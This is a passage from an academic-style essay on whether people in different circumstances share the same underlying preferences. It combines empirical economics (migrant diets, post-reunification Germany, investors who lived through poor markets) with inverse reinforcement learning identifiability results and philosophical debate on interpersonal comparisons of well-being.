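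The comparison between husbands and wives is stronger evidence. Women usually bought and cooked the food, so if the gap came from missing information or skills, it should have been larger when the wife was the migrant. But where the home diet was poor value, the gap was 3.3% when only the husband was a migrant and 1.9% when only the wife was. Atkin attributes this to husbands having more power over what the household ate, so that their tastes counted for more. The difference between husbands and wives was largest in the north of India, where women tend to have less say, and close to zero in the south.

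Unthinking habit is also an unlikely explanation, because migrants responded to the cost. Where their home diet was poor value, their purchases resembled it only about half as much as elsewhere. They seem to have known that familiar food cost more and to have accepted some of the extra cost.

This is good evidence that neighbours can want different things. It is also evidence of formation, because what people eat as children shapes what they like as adults. In earlier work, Atkin argued that regional tastes in India came to favour whatever grew well locally. Tastes are then correlated with prices, as they were with buses for Ana and Ben. An analyst who compared lifelong residents of rice-growing and wheat-growing regions, and assumed they had the same tastes, would overestimate how strongly people respond to prices. Unlike the fox, which should start liking the grapes again once they are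 within reach, many migrants went on preferring food that had become expensive.

The American evidence on diet is less clear about what people want. Allcott and colleagues estimated a model of grocery purchases, then simulated giving poor households the products and prices available to rich ones. The change closed only about 10% of the gap in how healthy the two groups' groceries were, and they attributed the other 90% to differences in demand. According to the model, the poorest quarter of households would pay $0.43 per 1,000 calories for the healthiest possible basket rather than the least healthy one, and the richest quarter would pay $1.14.

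However, two households could care equally about their health and still be willing to pay these different amounts. In their model, willingness to pay is the value someone places on healthy food divided by the value they place on an extra dollar, and an extra dollar is usually worth more to someone who has less money. Knowledge also plays a part. Education accounted statistically for about 20% of the difference in preferences between income groups, and scores on a nutrition quiz for another 14%. So some of the 90% probably comes from what people can afford and what they know.

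In the health-care study, the main evidence against habit is that patients' use of care fell as soon as they moved from Miami and then stayed about level. If they had used more care only because they were used to it, or because they were finishing treatments begun in Miami, their use would have kept falling. Finkelstein and colleagues conclude that the patients' share mostly reflects health or preferences that were stable over the period studied.

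### Countries, regimes and market crashes

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries, which together contain about 90% of the world's population. It measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and how readily people return favours and punish unfairness. Countries differed substantially, but people within the same country differed even more. This suggests that circumstances do not largely determine what people want, since people in the same country should then resemble one another.

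Part of the variation within countries must be noise in individual answers, which mostly averages out when we compare countries. Some of what they measured also doesn't belong to the reward, since patience is part of how people plan and trust depends on beliefs about others. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who assumes a shared reward, because people from the same country differ in what they want, and an analyst who compares countries has to deal with national differences as well.

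National differences in what people want don't show that a country's circumstances caused them, and even an obvious explanation such as wealth can fail. *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a summary of related work by the same team, reports that richer people within a country are often more willing to take risks, yet average willingness is frequently lower in more developed countries. If wealth had the same effect everywhere, average willingness should be higher in richer countries.

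The division of Germany came closer to an experiment. From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a communist system that redistributed income extensively. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did. The difference remained after they controlled for economic incentives, so it wasn't only because East Germans were poorer and stood to gain more. It was especially large among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. East Germans' views were moving towards those of West Germans, at a rate that would close the gap in one to two generations.

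*Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) extends the analysis and finds that the gap still existed 27 years after reunification and that convergence had slowed considerably. Evidence from people born after reunification suggests that parents passed on their preferences. These people never lived under communism, so their own habits from that time cannot explain their views.

Sorting is a serious objection to this research. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) reports that many social and economic differences between East and West were already visible before the Second World War. The war and the occupying forces also affected the two sides differently. A fifth of the East German population then left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left were not typical. If they were the people who most disliked a powerful state, those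 who stayed would have favoured one more strongly than West Germans did, even if communism had changed nobody's mind.

Sorting could also explain part of the age pattern, since older people belonged to the generations that had the chance to leave. But departures before 1961 don't easily explain convergence after 1990, which fits formation better. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary of the original study, gives indoctrination and getting used to a large public sector as possible causes. Either could change what people want from the state or what they believe it can do, so it remains unclear which was changing.

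The same difficulty arises with people who have lived through bad financial markets. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2011) used surveys of American households from 1960 to 2007. In any given year, people of different ages have lived through different market returns, so they could separate the effect of experience from those of age and current conditions. People who had experienced low stock returns reported less willingness to take financial risks and were less likely to own stocks, and those who did own stocks put a smaller share of their savings into them. Recent returns had a stronger effect than distant ones.

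This looks more like a change in what people expected than a change in what they wanted, such as a dislike of risk learned from losses. People who had experienced low returns also expected lower returns in future, and someone who expects stocks to do badly will avoid them even with an ordinary attitude to risk. People who had experienced low bond returns were also less likely to own bonds, whereas a general fear of risk would tend to make bonds more attractive than stocks.

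## Do people in different circumstances plan and form beliefs in the same way?

Malmendier and Nagel's investors acted on what they expected as well as what they wanted. Two people can therefore share a reward, face the same market and still behave differently. The theorems on comparing people rule this out by assuming that everyone has the same kind of *planner*, the process that turns a reward, beliefs and an environment into a policy.

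These theorems make three assumptions about how people plan. First, people know the true dynamics, so Ben knows that his bus runs half the time. Second, they apply the same discount factor at every step, and the observer knows that factor. Third, everyone has the same temperature, so their choices are equally random. An unknown discount factor already caused problems in the comparison of Ana with a more patient Ben, and beliefs and temperature cause problems too.

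### One temperature for everyone

Suppose Ben shares Ana's reward and his bus runs half the time, but his temperature is 2 and hers is 1. His higher temperature lowers his log-odds of leaving town 1 from 1/3 to 1/6. An analyst who gives both of them a temperature of 1 can still find a shared reward that fits their choices perfectly. In that reward, a day in town 2 is worth 1.5 more than a day in town 1, instead of the true 1, and the ride there is worth −0.5. The analyst has mistaken the extra randomness in Ben's choices for a dislike of buses, which neither neighbour has.

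The analyst could treat Ben's temperature as another unknown, but that doesn't help in this example. Every temperature λ gives a reward that fits, with town 2 valued at 2 − λ/2. It would help if the neighbours had a net dislike of travelling. Each neighbour's log-odds of travelling would then have a nonzero sum over the two towns, and the ratio of Ana's sum to Ben's would give the ratio of their temperatures.

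Even that calculation assumes that Ana and Ben share a reward. We can't tell from Ben's behaviour whether he has Ana's reward and a temperature of 2, or half her reward and a temperature of 1. This is only a choice of unit when we study one person, but it determines whether two people share a reward. An analyst who assumes a common temperature measures each person's reward in units set by the randomness of that person's own choices, and then treats the two units as equal.

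*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proved that if an analyst studies one soft-optimal person and assumes the wrong temperature, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. It also proved that no other error about the planner has this guarantee. The guarantee doesn't extend to pooled data, as the mistaken inference that Ana dislikes buses shows.

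### When the planner is unknown too

If the analyst knows nothing about the planner, behaviour doesn't restrict the reward at all. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Any reward fits the observed behaviour when it is paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever reward it receives.

Their setting has no randomness, so suppose that Ana always leaves town 1 and never leaves town 2. Besides the ordinary explanation, that she likes town 2 and plans sensibly, there are some degenerate ones:

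- she wants nothing, and would do the same whatever she wanted
- she looks only at today, and gets a reward of 1 for each thing she actually does and 0 for anything else
- she gets −1 for each thing she actually does, and always picks the worst option

Scientists usually deal with silly explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and found that this preference doesn't rule out the silly explanations. Given any planner and reward that fit the policy, a program can run the planner on the reward to get the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the three explanations above. Each is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest explanation, so the sensible explanation can't be much shorter than the silly ones.

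The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as picking the largest number from a list, have short programs.

They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the silly ones, because it would have to specify every human bias and its strength. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. They support the conjecture with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational.

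Another problem doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of Ana's reward and also reverse her planner, she hates town 2 and pursues what she hates. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. I find this the most worrying of the results, because both explanations predict the same actions for Ana in every case but imply opposite conclusions about what would be good for her.

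An assistant acting for Ana without any assumption about her planner could not guarantee a low loss. Whatever it did, some reward that fits her behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest possible.

### More people, more planners

Observing more people doesn't help identify their shared reward if each person may have a different planner. Suppose we observe a hundred neighbours and pick any reward, such as one that makes town 1 by far the best place to live. For each neighbour, there is a planner that would produce their behaviour from that reward, so assuming that they all share a reward doesn't rule any reward out.

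Requiring everyone to have the same planner isn't enough to identify the reward either. A planner takes the environment into account, so an unrestricted one can produce Ana's policy when the bus is reliable and Ben's when it runs half the time, whatever the reward. Only different behaviour by neighbours in identical environments could rule out such a planner. Even if the shared planner has to be simple, the neighbours' behaviour still fits the reversed explanation, in which they all hate town 2 and pursue what they hate.

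The analyst therefore has to tightly limit how planners can vary. In the two-town example, each new neighbour adds two numbers, the log-odds of leaving each town. If two features of each neighbour's planner are free to vary, they can usually be adjusted to fit both numbers, whatever the reward is.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from behaviour under such limits. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, though the reward may differ. They also assumed either that the analyst knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. Either assumption excludes the reversed explanation. For example, tasks with known rewards would show whether the person pursues or avoids those rewards.

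Shah and colleagues simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or over- or underestimated the risk of slipping off course. Each type also had a noisy counterpart, making twelve types in all. The researchers used a neural network as the planner. In the version with known rewards, they trained the network on 7,000 tasks and then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the version without known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together.

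They scored each inferred reward by how much of the attainable true reward a perfect planner would collect by following it.

| Method | Average score over the twelve types |
|---|---|
| Network assumes the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Network assumes the person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner learned without known rewards, starting from optimal | 86.4% |
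| Same, without the optimal starting point | 2.6% |

In the last row, the method had neither known rewards nor any assumption about how well people plan, and it learned almost nothing about what they wanted, which is close to the theoretical result.

Learning the planner also introduced error, because the network could only approximate planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed optimal behaviour, the score for optimal people rose from 86.9% to 98.1%. The exact planner did better than the one learned from known rewards for all six noise-free types, including the biased ones. It did much worse for most of the noisy types, scoring about 9% for two of them. In these tests, a wrong assumption about bias therefore hurt the score less than a wrong assumption about noise.

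All of this work used thousands of simulated tasks. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of a common planner across tasks strong, since people have special habits of thought for particular kinds of task. Their method compares the same person across different settings, so comparing different people requires an even stronger assumption.

### What Ana thinks about the bus

Beliefs are the part of the planner most likely to differ with circumstances. Suppose the analyst gets everything else right but doesn't know how reliable Ana and Ben think their buses are. Each row of this table fits both neighbours perfectly.

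| Extra value of a day in town 2 | Worth of the ride to town 2 | Ana thinks her bus runs | Ben thinks his bus runs | Ana's chance of leaving town 1 once convinced that her bus always runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.622 |
| 2 | 0 | 33% | 20% | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 20% | 0.646 |

In the second row, the neighbours like town 2 twice as much but have little faith in the buses. Observing more neighbours would not rule this row out. A neighbour who knows that their bus runs a fraction q of the time behaves just like someone who values town 2 at 2 and thinks the bus runs q/(2 + q) of the time. Leaving even one belief per person free is therefore enough to prevent us from identifying the shared reward.

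The economist Charles Manski made the general point in 2004 that observed choices may be consistent with many combinations of expectations and preferences, so an analyst can't tell from choices alone which combination people have. Rawat and Rust reach the same conclusion in their survey. Ana's policy supplies two numbers, but by their count the two-town example has 11 unknowns for one person: the discount factor, two rewards measured against an anchor, and eight believed probabilities.

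Most researchers close this gap by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. That is reasonable for a bus that Ana takes most weeks, because she would notice if it ran every time, but less so for someone who gave up on the bus years ago and never found out that it had improved. Rawat and Rust call the assumption strong and point out that newer methods that skip estimating the dynamics still rely on it.

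If the analyst already knows the reward, behaviour can instead be used to infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson and co-authors (2025), who assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, Anderson and co-authors could infer how servers thought each serve direction affected their chances, and they attribute the servers' suboptimal play to mistaken beliefs. Few everyday situations have such an obvious reward. Rawat and Rust also note that there is little work on distinguishing mistaken beliefs from an inability to plan well.

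### Broken promises and empty wallets

An experiment with young children shows how quickly circumstances can change beliefs. In 2013, Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin had an adult promise children better art supplies. The adult brought the supplies to some children but only apologized to the others. The children then took the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. Those whose adult had kept the promises waited much longer.

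Suppose two children can each eat one marshmallow now or wait for the two an adult has promised, and both have a discount factor of 0.8 over the whole wait. The first child trusts the adult, so two marshmallows later are worth 1.6 now, and the child waits. The second child thinks there is only an even chance of getting them, so waiting is worth 0.8, and the child eats the one on the table. An observer who assumed that both children believed the promise would put the second child's discount factor below 0.5 and call the child impatient.

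The experimenters decided which children met the unreliable adult, so existing differences between the children are unlikely to explain the result. But the study was small, and a broken promise might also have upset the children or made them like the adult less. The study shows that a short wait is weak evidence of impatience, but not that children from unstable homes fail to wait for the same reason.

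Poverty might affect planning more directly, by using up attention. Also in 2013, Anandi Mani, Sendhil Mullainathan, Eldar Shafir and Jiaying Zhao asked shoppers in New Jersey to think about paying for a car repair and then gave them reasoning tests. Poorer shoppers did worse after thinking about an expensive repair than after a cheap one, while richer shoppers did equally well after either. They also tested sugar-cane farmers in India, who did better after the harvest, when they had money, than before it. If this is right, the same person plans in different ways at different times of the year.

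The claim is disputed. Jelte Wicherts and Annemarie Zand Scholten reanalysed the shopping-mall data using shoppers' actual incomes instead of dividing the shoppers into rich and poor, and did not find the effect. They also argued that the tests were so easy that richer shoppers' scores could not vary much. Later attempts to repeat studies from the wider literature on scarcity have had mixed results.

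Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang (2016) randomly assigned low-income Americans to be surveyed just before or just after payday. They found no difference in cognitive performance or in the quality of decisions. People surveyed before payday favoured sooner payments more strongly, as if they were more present-biased, but showed no such difference when choosing when to do some work. Someone who is short of cash has a good reason to want money today, but that reason doesn't apply to the timing of a tedious task. The simplest reading is that payday eased people's cash constraints without changing how they plan, although a payday is a much smaller change than a harvest.

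### How far a wrong planner distorts the reward

No model of human planning is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking of policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this isn't guaranteed. They measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can reach 0.5, where the two are almost unrelated. The same is true of errors in the dynamics.

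The reason is potential shaping. Suppose the analyst puts Ana's discount factor at 0.51 when it is 0.5. One of the rewards that fit her behaviour adds an extra 1,000 each morning she is in town 2 and subtracts 510 for every action that takes her there or keeps her there. At a factor of 0.51, the two amounts cancel. At her real factor, the 1,000 is worth only 500 the evening before, so she seems to lose 10 for each night in town 2. An adviser who used this reward would keep her out of the town she likes.

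This example depends on enormous payments that almost cancel, and on the fact that many different rewards fit one person's record. A comparison that passes the rank test removes that ambiguity. If the analyst assumes 0.51 for both Ana and Ben, and Ben's bus runs half the time, the inferred value of town 2 is 0.987 instead of 1. Errors that affect the two people differently are more dangerous, as in the earlier case where only Ben's temperature was wrong.

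Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that a tiny error can ruin the inference in the worst case. Their construction gives the person a small bias at exactly the actions that happen to be in the record, which they consider unlikely in practice. They then proved a more hopeful result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

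The model's error is how far its action probabilities are from the true ones (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence), averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c comes from an assumption that Hong and colleagues call strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate more likely to choose vanilla. They give a simple navigation problem where the assumption fails.

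If a person has mistaken beliefs about the dynamics, the model's error is at most a constant times the size of the mistake, but the constant can be large. With two actions and rewards of at most 1, it is 16 at a discount factor of 0.5 and 400 at 0.9.

Hong and colleagues tested the result in small grids and in a game where the player lands a spacecraft. In one test, ten people played the game and tended to misjudge gravity, crashing before they had moved far enough sideways. An analyst's estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily as the model of their play moved from near-perfect towards how they actually played.

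The two papers reach such different conclusions mainly because they differ in which rewards they consider possible. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify the reward if the model were right, and in their experiments the unknown reward is a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow any reward, and they acknowledge that restricting the possibilities could avoid some of their negative results. Comparing several people falls between these cases, because the comparison can identify the reward, but the reward usually has many unknown numbers.

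A planner's bias can make its reward easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and measured how much an observer who knew the bias could learn about the reward. In random environments with ten states, all but one of the biases revealed more at some strength than perfect rationality did. In a driving task with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever their reward, so their driving revealed almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so watching them removed about half of the observer's uncertainty.

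The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. Treating a biased person as merely noisy could give worse answers than ignoring the person's behaviour. Chan and colleagues found that knowing the kind of bias, without its exact strength, was often enough to do much better. This suggests that differences in how people plan can be useful when comparing them, as a known difference in patience was, provided the analyst can find out independently what those differences are.

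### Asking people and testing them

Manski proposed asking people to state their expectations as probabilities and combining the answers with their choices. If Ana says her bus always runs and Ben says his runs half the time, only the first row of the table on beliefs remains possible. The answers need to be fairly close to the beliefs people act on. If Ben says 40% but acts on a belief of 50%, the inferred value of town 2 falls to 0.89 and the ride seems to be worth 0.11. People often round such answers, and some say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea.

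Controlled tasks can measure other parts of the planner. An experimenter can state the probabilities, pay for points and watch how people choose. This provides the tasks with known rewards that Shah and colleagues needed. The analyst then has to assume that people plan their bus trips the same way they plan in the experiment. This assumption is hard to check because, as Chan and colleagues point out, nobody has a record of real people's true rewards to compare with the inferred ones.

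The experimenter also has to assume how much the points are worth to each person. Suppose Ana and Ben each choose repeatedly between 2 points and nothing. Ana takes the points 88% of the time and Ben 73%, so her log-odds are 2 and his are 1. If a point is worth the same to both, Ben's temperature is twice Ana's, and the analyst can correct for it when comparing their bus trips. If a point is worth half as much to Ben, their temperatures are equal and the correction would introduce an error. Paying them in money doesn't remove the need for this assumption, because a dollar may also be worth more to one of them.

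## Does a common reward explain people's differences or only redescribe them?

When Ana and Ben behave differently and their buses don't explain it, an analyst can look for some other difference in their circumstances before concluding that they want different things. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists should always do this, and keep looking until they find a difference in the prices people face or in their incomes. The Latin title means that there is no disputing about tastes. Stigler and Becker took this to mean that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. People usually take it to mean that tastes differ and that argument can't change them.

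The proposal is less absurd than it sounds, because Stigler and Becker count far more than money as a price. They assume that people want goods such as concert tickets and groceries only as inputs, which they combine with time and skill to produce the things they want for their own sake. Someone with more skill can produce the same amount with less time or fewer goods, and so faces a lower price.

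### Learning to like music

The more good music people hear, the more of it they tend to want. The economist Alfred Marshall put this down to a change in their tastes, but Stigler and Becker explain it with tastes that never change. In their model, everyone has the same utility function U(M, Z), where M is the appreciation of music and Z is everything else. Listeners have to produce the appreciation themselves:

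M = M(t, S)

Here t is the time they spend listening and S is their skill, which Stigler and Becker call music capital. An extra hour gives a skilled listener more appreciation than it gives a beginner. Skill at age j comes from education, E, and from all the appreciation at earlier ages:

S_j = h(M_{j−1}, M_{j−2}, …, E_j)

The price of appreciation is therefore mostly the price of time:

price = wage / (appreciation from an extra hour) − value of the time saved later

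The last term is there because listening now builds skill, which makes later listening more productive.

Suppose an hour is worth 20 to a listener. As a beginner she gets 1 unit of appreciation from an hour of listening, and after some years she gets 2. If we ignore the last term, the price of a unit has fallen from 20 to 10. She now consumes more appreciation because it is cheaper, just as she might eat more bread if its price halved.

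Whether she also spends more time on music depends on the elasticity of her demand, roughly the percentage by which her consumption rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is always 2, halving the price makes her consume four times as much appreciation, which takes twice as many hours. If it is always 0.5, she consumes 41% more appreciation in 29% fewer hours. So she spends more and more time on music only if her elasticity is above 1.

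Heroin works the other way round. The user wants euphoria, but past euphoria makes it harder to produce more, so the price of euphoria rises with use. If that price doubles and the elasticity is 0.5, the user gets 29% less euphoria and takes 41% more heroin. Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes heroin addiction, whereas people usually assume that addiction makes demand inelastic. They also derive a test. If people use more and more of something, elastic demand suggests a beneficial addiction, like music, and inelastic demand suggests a harmful one. Economists can estimate the elasticity separately, from how people respond when the prices of what they use change.

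Stigler and Becker treat habits, advertising and fashion in a similar way. For example, they argue that older people often change their behaviour less than younger people when their country develops because they have fewer years left to benefit from learning new skills, not because they are more attached to tradition. The same reasoning could explain part of the larger gap in political views among older East Germans.

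They reject even the explanation that Ben is more patient than Ana. They add in a footnote that consistently assuming stable preferences implies that nobody discounts the future merely because it comes later. If Ben seems patient, something in his circumstances must make waiting easier for him.

### The case for continuing to look

Stigler and Becker concede that they can't prove their thesis directly, and they list several things it doesn't yet explain, including inflation. They defend the thesis by arguing that it leads to better research. An economist who is free to say that people simply want different things will stop there, and since tastes can differ in any way, this explanation fits everything. They call it a "convenient crutch" for an analysis that has run into trouble, and say that assuming tastes differ has not clarified any significant behaviour.

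The example of Ben's unnoticed fare supports them, since an analyst who accepted a dislike of buses as the explanation would never have discovered the fare. But the example only gives a reason to look for a difference in circumstances first, and doesn't show that one always exists.

Pollak (2002) makes the most direct objection in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*. If nobody can observe people's skill at producing appreciation, then saying that Ana has more skill and saying that she likes music more are two descriptions of the same behaviour. Pollak calls the choice between them mere semantics when the aim is to predict behaviour. But whether a policy makes people better or worse off can depend on which description is right. The choice can also matter for prediction once someone can change the hidden variable on its own, as with Ben's fare.

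Rosenberg (1985), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, points out that economists can't easily do without tastes. Tastes and expectations together determine what people choose, and welfare economists judge social arrangements by how they balance conflicting preferences. Rosenberg calls Becker's theory a rearrangement of ordinary consumer theory because economists can derive the ordinary theory from it. A shared liking for "appreciation" is still a taste, and is harder to observe than a liking for Mozart.

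A different kind of objection comes from Frank Knight, a Chicago economist of an earlier generation. Knight died before Stigler and Becker published their article, so Emmett (2006) wrote the reply he might have given, *De gustibus est disputandum*. The title drops the "non", as Knight had done in a 1934 letter arguing that value judgements are the only thing people can discuss. The paper also quotes passages in which Knight says that a science needs a stable subject matter, and that people's reactions depend so heavily on their individual histories that accurate classification is hopeless. Econlib (2013) quotes his view that "life is at bottom an exploration in the field of values".

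Stigler and Becker could answer that music capital is a record of a person's history. But on Knight's view, someone who comes to love music may have discovered that it is worth loving, whereas in Stigler and Becker's model she has become better at producing something she wanted from the start. Survey evidence doesn't easily separate these accounts. *Demand*, a handbook chapter on the economics of culture, reports that Italians who make music listen to all kinds of it, while others listen mainly to popular music. The chapter connects such patterns with both Stigler and Becker's theory and "learning by consuming", in which people find out what they like by trying things.

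Pollak reports that Becker stopped treating stable preferences as a foundation of his approach and began to model how preferences form. In *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker (1996) describes past experience and social influence as stocks of personal and social capital.

### Writing the person into the state

We can state precisely the worry that a common reward is only a relabelling. Suppose K people have rewards r_1, …, r_K, which can be as different as we like. We give each person a trait x, numbered from 1 to K, and count it as part of the state, so that a person's state is now the pair (s, x). Then we define a single reward for everyone:

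R((s, x), a) = r_x(s, a)

The trait never changes, so a person with trait x moves from (s, x) to (s', x) with the same probability as they moved from s to s' before. All K people now have the reward R and behave exactly as they did. Suppose Ana has trait 1 and loves town 2, while Ben has trait 2 and hates it. They still "share" a reward, in which town 2 is good for people with trait 1 and bad for people with trait 2. No behaviour could contradict the claim that people share a reward in this sense.

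It also does nothing to help the analyst find the reward. A fixed trait is an exogenous variable, so by the impossibility theorem of Rolland and colleagues, no number of people can identify R up to a constant if there is more than one trait. For fixed traits, we can also count what remains unknown. Nobody ever moves from one trait to another, so no equation connects the values for trait 1 with those for trait 2. If we sort the linear system by trait, it splits into separate blocks:

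| | Values for people with trait 1 | Values for people with trait 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equations for trait 1 | block 1 | 0 |
| Equations for trait 2 | 0 | block 2 |

Suppose the analyst observes people with each of n traits in the same two environments. Each trait's block has 2|S| unknown values and a rank of at most 2|S| − 1, because adding a constant to the reward for one trait changes nobody's behaviour. The rank of the whole system is therefore at most n(2|S| − 1). Identifying R up to a single constant would require a rank of 2n|S| − 1, which is n − 1 higher. With two traits and Ana's and Ben's two kinds of bus, the rank is 6 and the requirement is 7. The analyst can learn what people with each trait want, but only up to a separate constant for each trait.

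If the analyst sees people with a given trait in only one environment, their reward is as ambiguous as one inferred from a single person's record, with one free number for every state. This happens if Ana has trait 1 and Ben has trait 2. Once the reward can depend on their traits in any way, the equations that gave us their shared reward no longer hold, and we have to study them separately.

| Assumption about Ana and Ben | Numbers in the reward | Numbers left free | Conditions the data could fail |
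|---|---|---|---|
| They have the same reward | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben minds every trip more, by the same unknown amount | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Each has a trait that may affect the reward in any way | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Ana and Ben's behaviour supplies four numbers in every row, so pooling their records helps only if the analyst assumes that their traits don't affect the reward, or affect it only in a limited way. In the middle row, the analyst can still recover everything except the usual constant. Ben's extra dislike of travelling is half the difference between his and Ana's summed log-odds, and after correcting for it the analyst can solve for the rest as before. But estimating that extra dislike uses the one condition that might have shown the assumption to be false.

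People acquire music capital by listening, so it is not a fixed trait. How much someone practises today depends partly on how much they value being skilled tomorrow, so the equations connect the skilled states with the unskilled ones. Comparing people whose lessons work at different rates could reveal what skill is worth to them, as comparing Ana's and Ben's buses revealed what town 2 was worth. Stigler and Becker's model is therefore more informative than the bare relabelling, as long as someone can measure the skill.

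### Whose life is better?

The free constants matter when we compare how well people's lives are going. Choices show how people with a trait rank the options open to them, but not whether it is better to have that trait. Economists and philosophers have argued about this problem since the 1950s, and one popular solution uses the same construction as R.

The economist John Harsanyi wanted to compare how well off different people are, using only facts about preferences. Ordinary preferences don't allow this, because Ana and Ben each rank only the possibilities for their own lives. Harsanyi therefore used *extended preferences*, which rank combinations of living conditions and personal characteristics, such as living in town 2 with Ana's tastes and living in town 1 with Ben's. If everyone had the same extended preferences, those preferences would settle every comparison of who is better off.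 Harsanyi thought that everyone does have the same ones. His *similarity postulate* assumes that people respond to things in much the same way once we allow for differences in biology and upbringing.

Serge-Christophe Kolm argued for the same conclusion in 1972. If two people's preferences differ, something must have caused the difference. If we include that cause in the description of what they are choosing between, their preferences become identical. Kolm called this shared preference a *fundamental preference*.

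John Rawls objected in 1982 that people who ranked all lives by one shared standard would be "bare persons". They would have to be ready to give up any conviction or attachment if they expected more satisfaction from having a different character. Rawls thought that citizens who disagree deeply about what makes a life good could not accept such a standard as a basis for justice.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that the construction fails for a simpler reason. In Broome's example, a person's preferences between comfort c and excitement e depend on age, t:

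U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

Someone with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement has a utility of 3.89 at age 50 and 3.93 at age 60. This increase does not show that they are better off at 60 or that they like getting older. If we divide the formula by t/100, the person's choices between comfort and excitement stay the same at every age, but their utility now falls from 7.78 at age 50 to 6.55 at age 60. Age is a cause of the preferences here, but the formula does not show whether anyone wants to be older. The free constant for each trait in R is an instance of the same problem.

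Broome applies this to Harsanyi and Kolm by comparing an academic with a financial adviser. Broome prefers being an academic with an academic's values to being a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, and expects the adviser to prefer the opposite. Both know that they would feel differently if they had lived the other life. Adding the causes of their values to the description of each life doesn't remove the disagreement, because the academic still judges both descriptions by an academic's values. Kolm overlooks that these causes also shape the preferences of the person comparing the lives.

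Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, agree that extended preferences differ even among rational, fully informed people. But they defend the idea that people have such preferences. Some philosophers had doubted whether Ana could sensibly want to be Ben, since she knows this is impossible. Greaves and Lederman reply that a sick person can want to be well without believing that they are.

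If extended preferences differ, someone has to combine them into a single ranking, and this can go badly wrong. Suppose Ana and Ben both want a tram for themselves, but everyone, including the two of them, would rather be

- Ana without a tram than Ben with one
- Ben without a tram than Ana with one.

If we respect both what Ana and Ben want for themselves and what everyone agrees on, then Ana is better off with a tram than without one, Ana without a tram is better off than Ben with one, Ben is better off with a tram than without one, and Ben without a tram is better off than Ana with one. These comparisons can't form a ranking because they go in a circle.

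Requiring everyone to accept each person's ranking of the possibilities for their own life would avoid the circle. Ana then couldn't think that Ben would be better off without the tram he wants. But Greaves and Lederman argue that ordinary standards of rationality and full information don't justify this requirement. They conclude that the approach must either override what people want for their own lives, leave a great many comparisons unsettled, or make the link between preferences and wellbeing implausibly complicated.

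In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) ranks combinations of psychological and physical states only partially, so some pairs have no ranking.

Another possibility is to compare how satisfied people feel. Greaves and Lederman note that Harsanyi sometimes seems to have thought about wellbeing this way. After Broome's paper, Kolm returned to the subject in *The meaning of "fundamental preferences"* (1995), where he calls these preferences "eudemonistic", meaning that they concern happiness. The academic and the adviser could agree about which life contains more happiness and still want different lives. But the comparison would then rest on facts about happiness, which an analyst couldn't get from a record of choices.

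### What a relabelling can't predict

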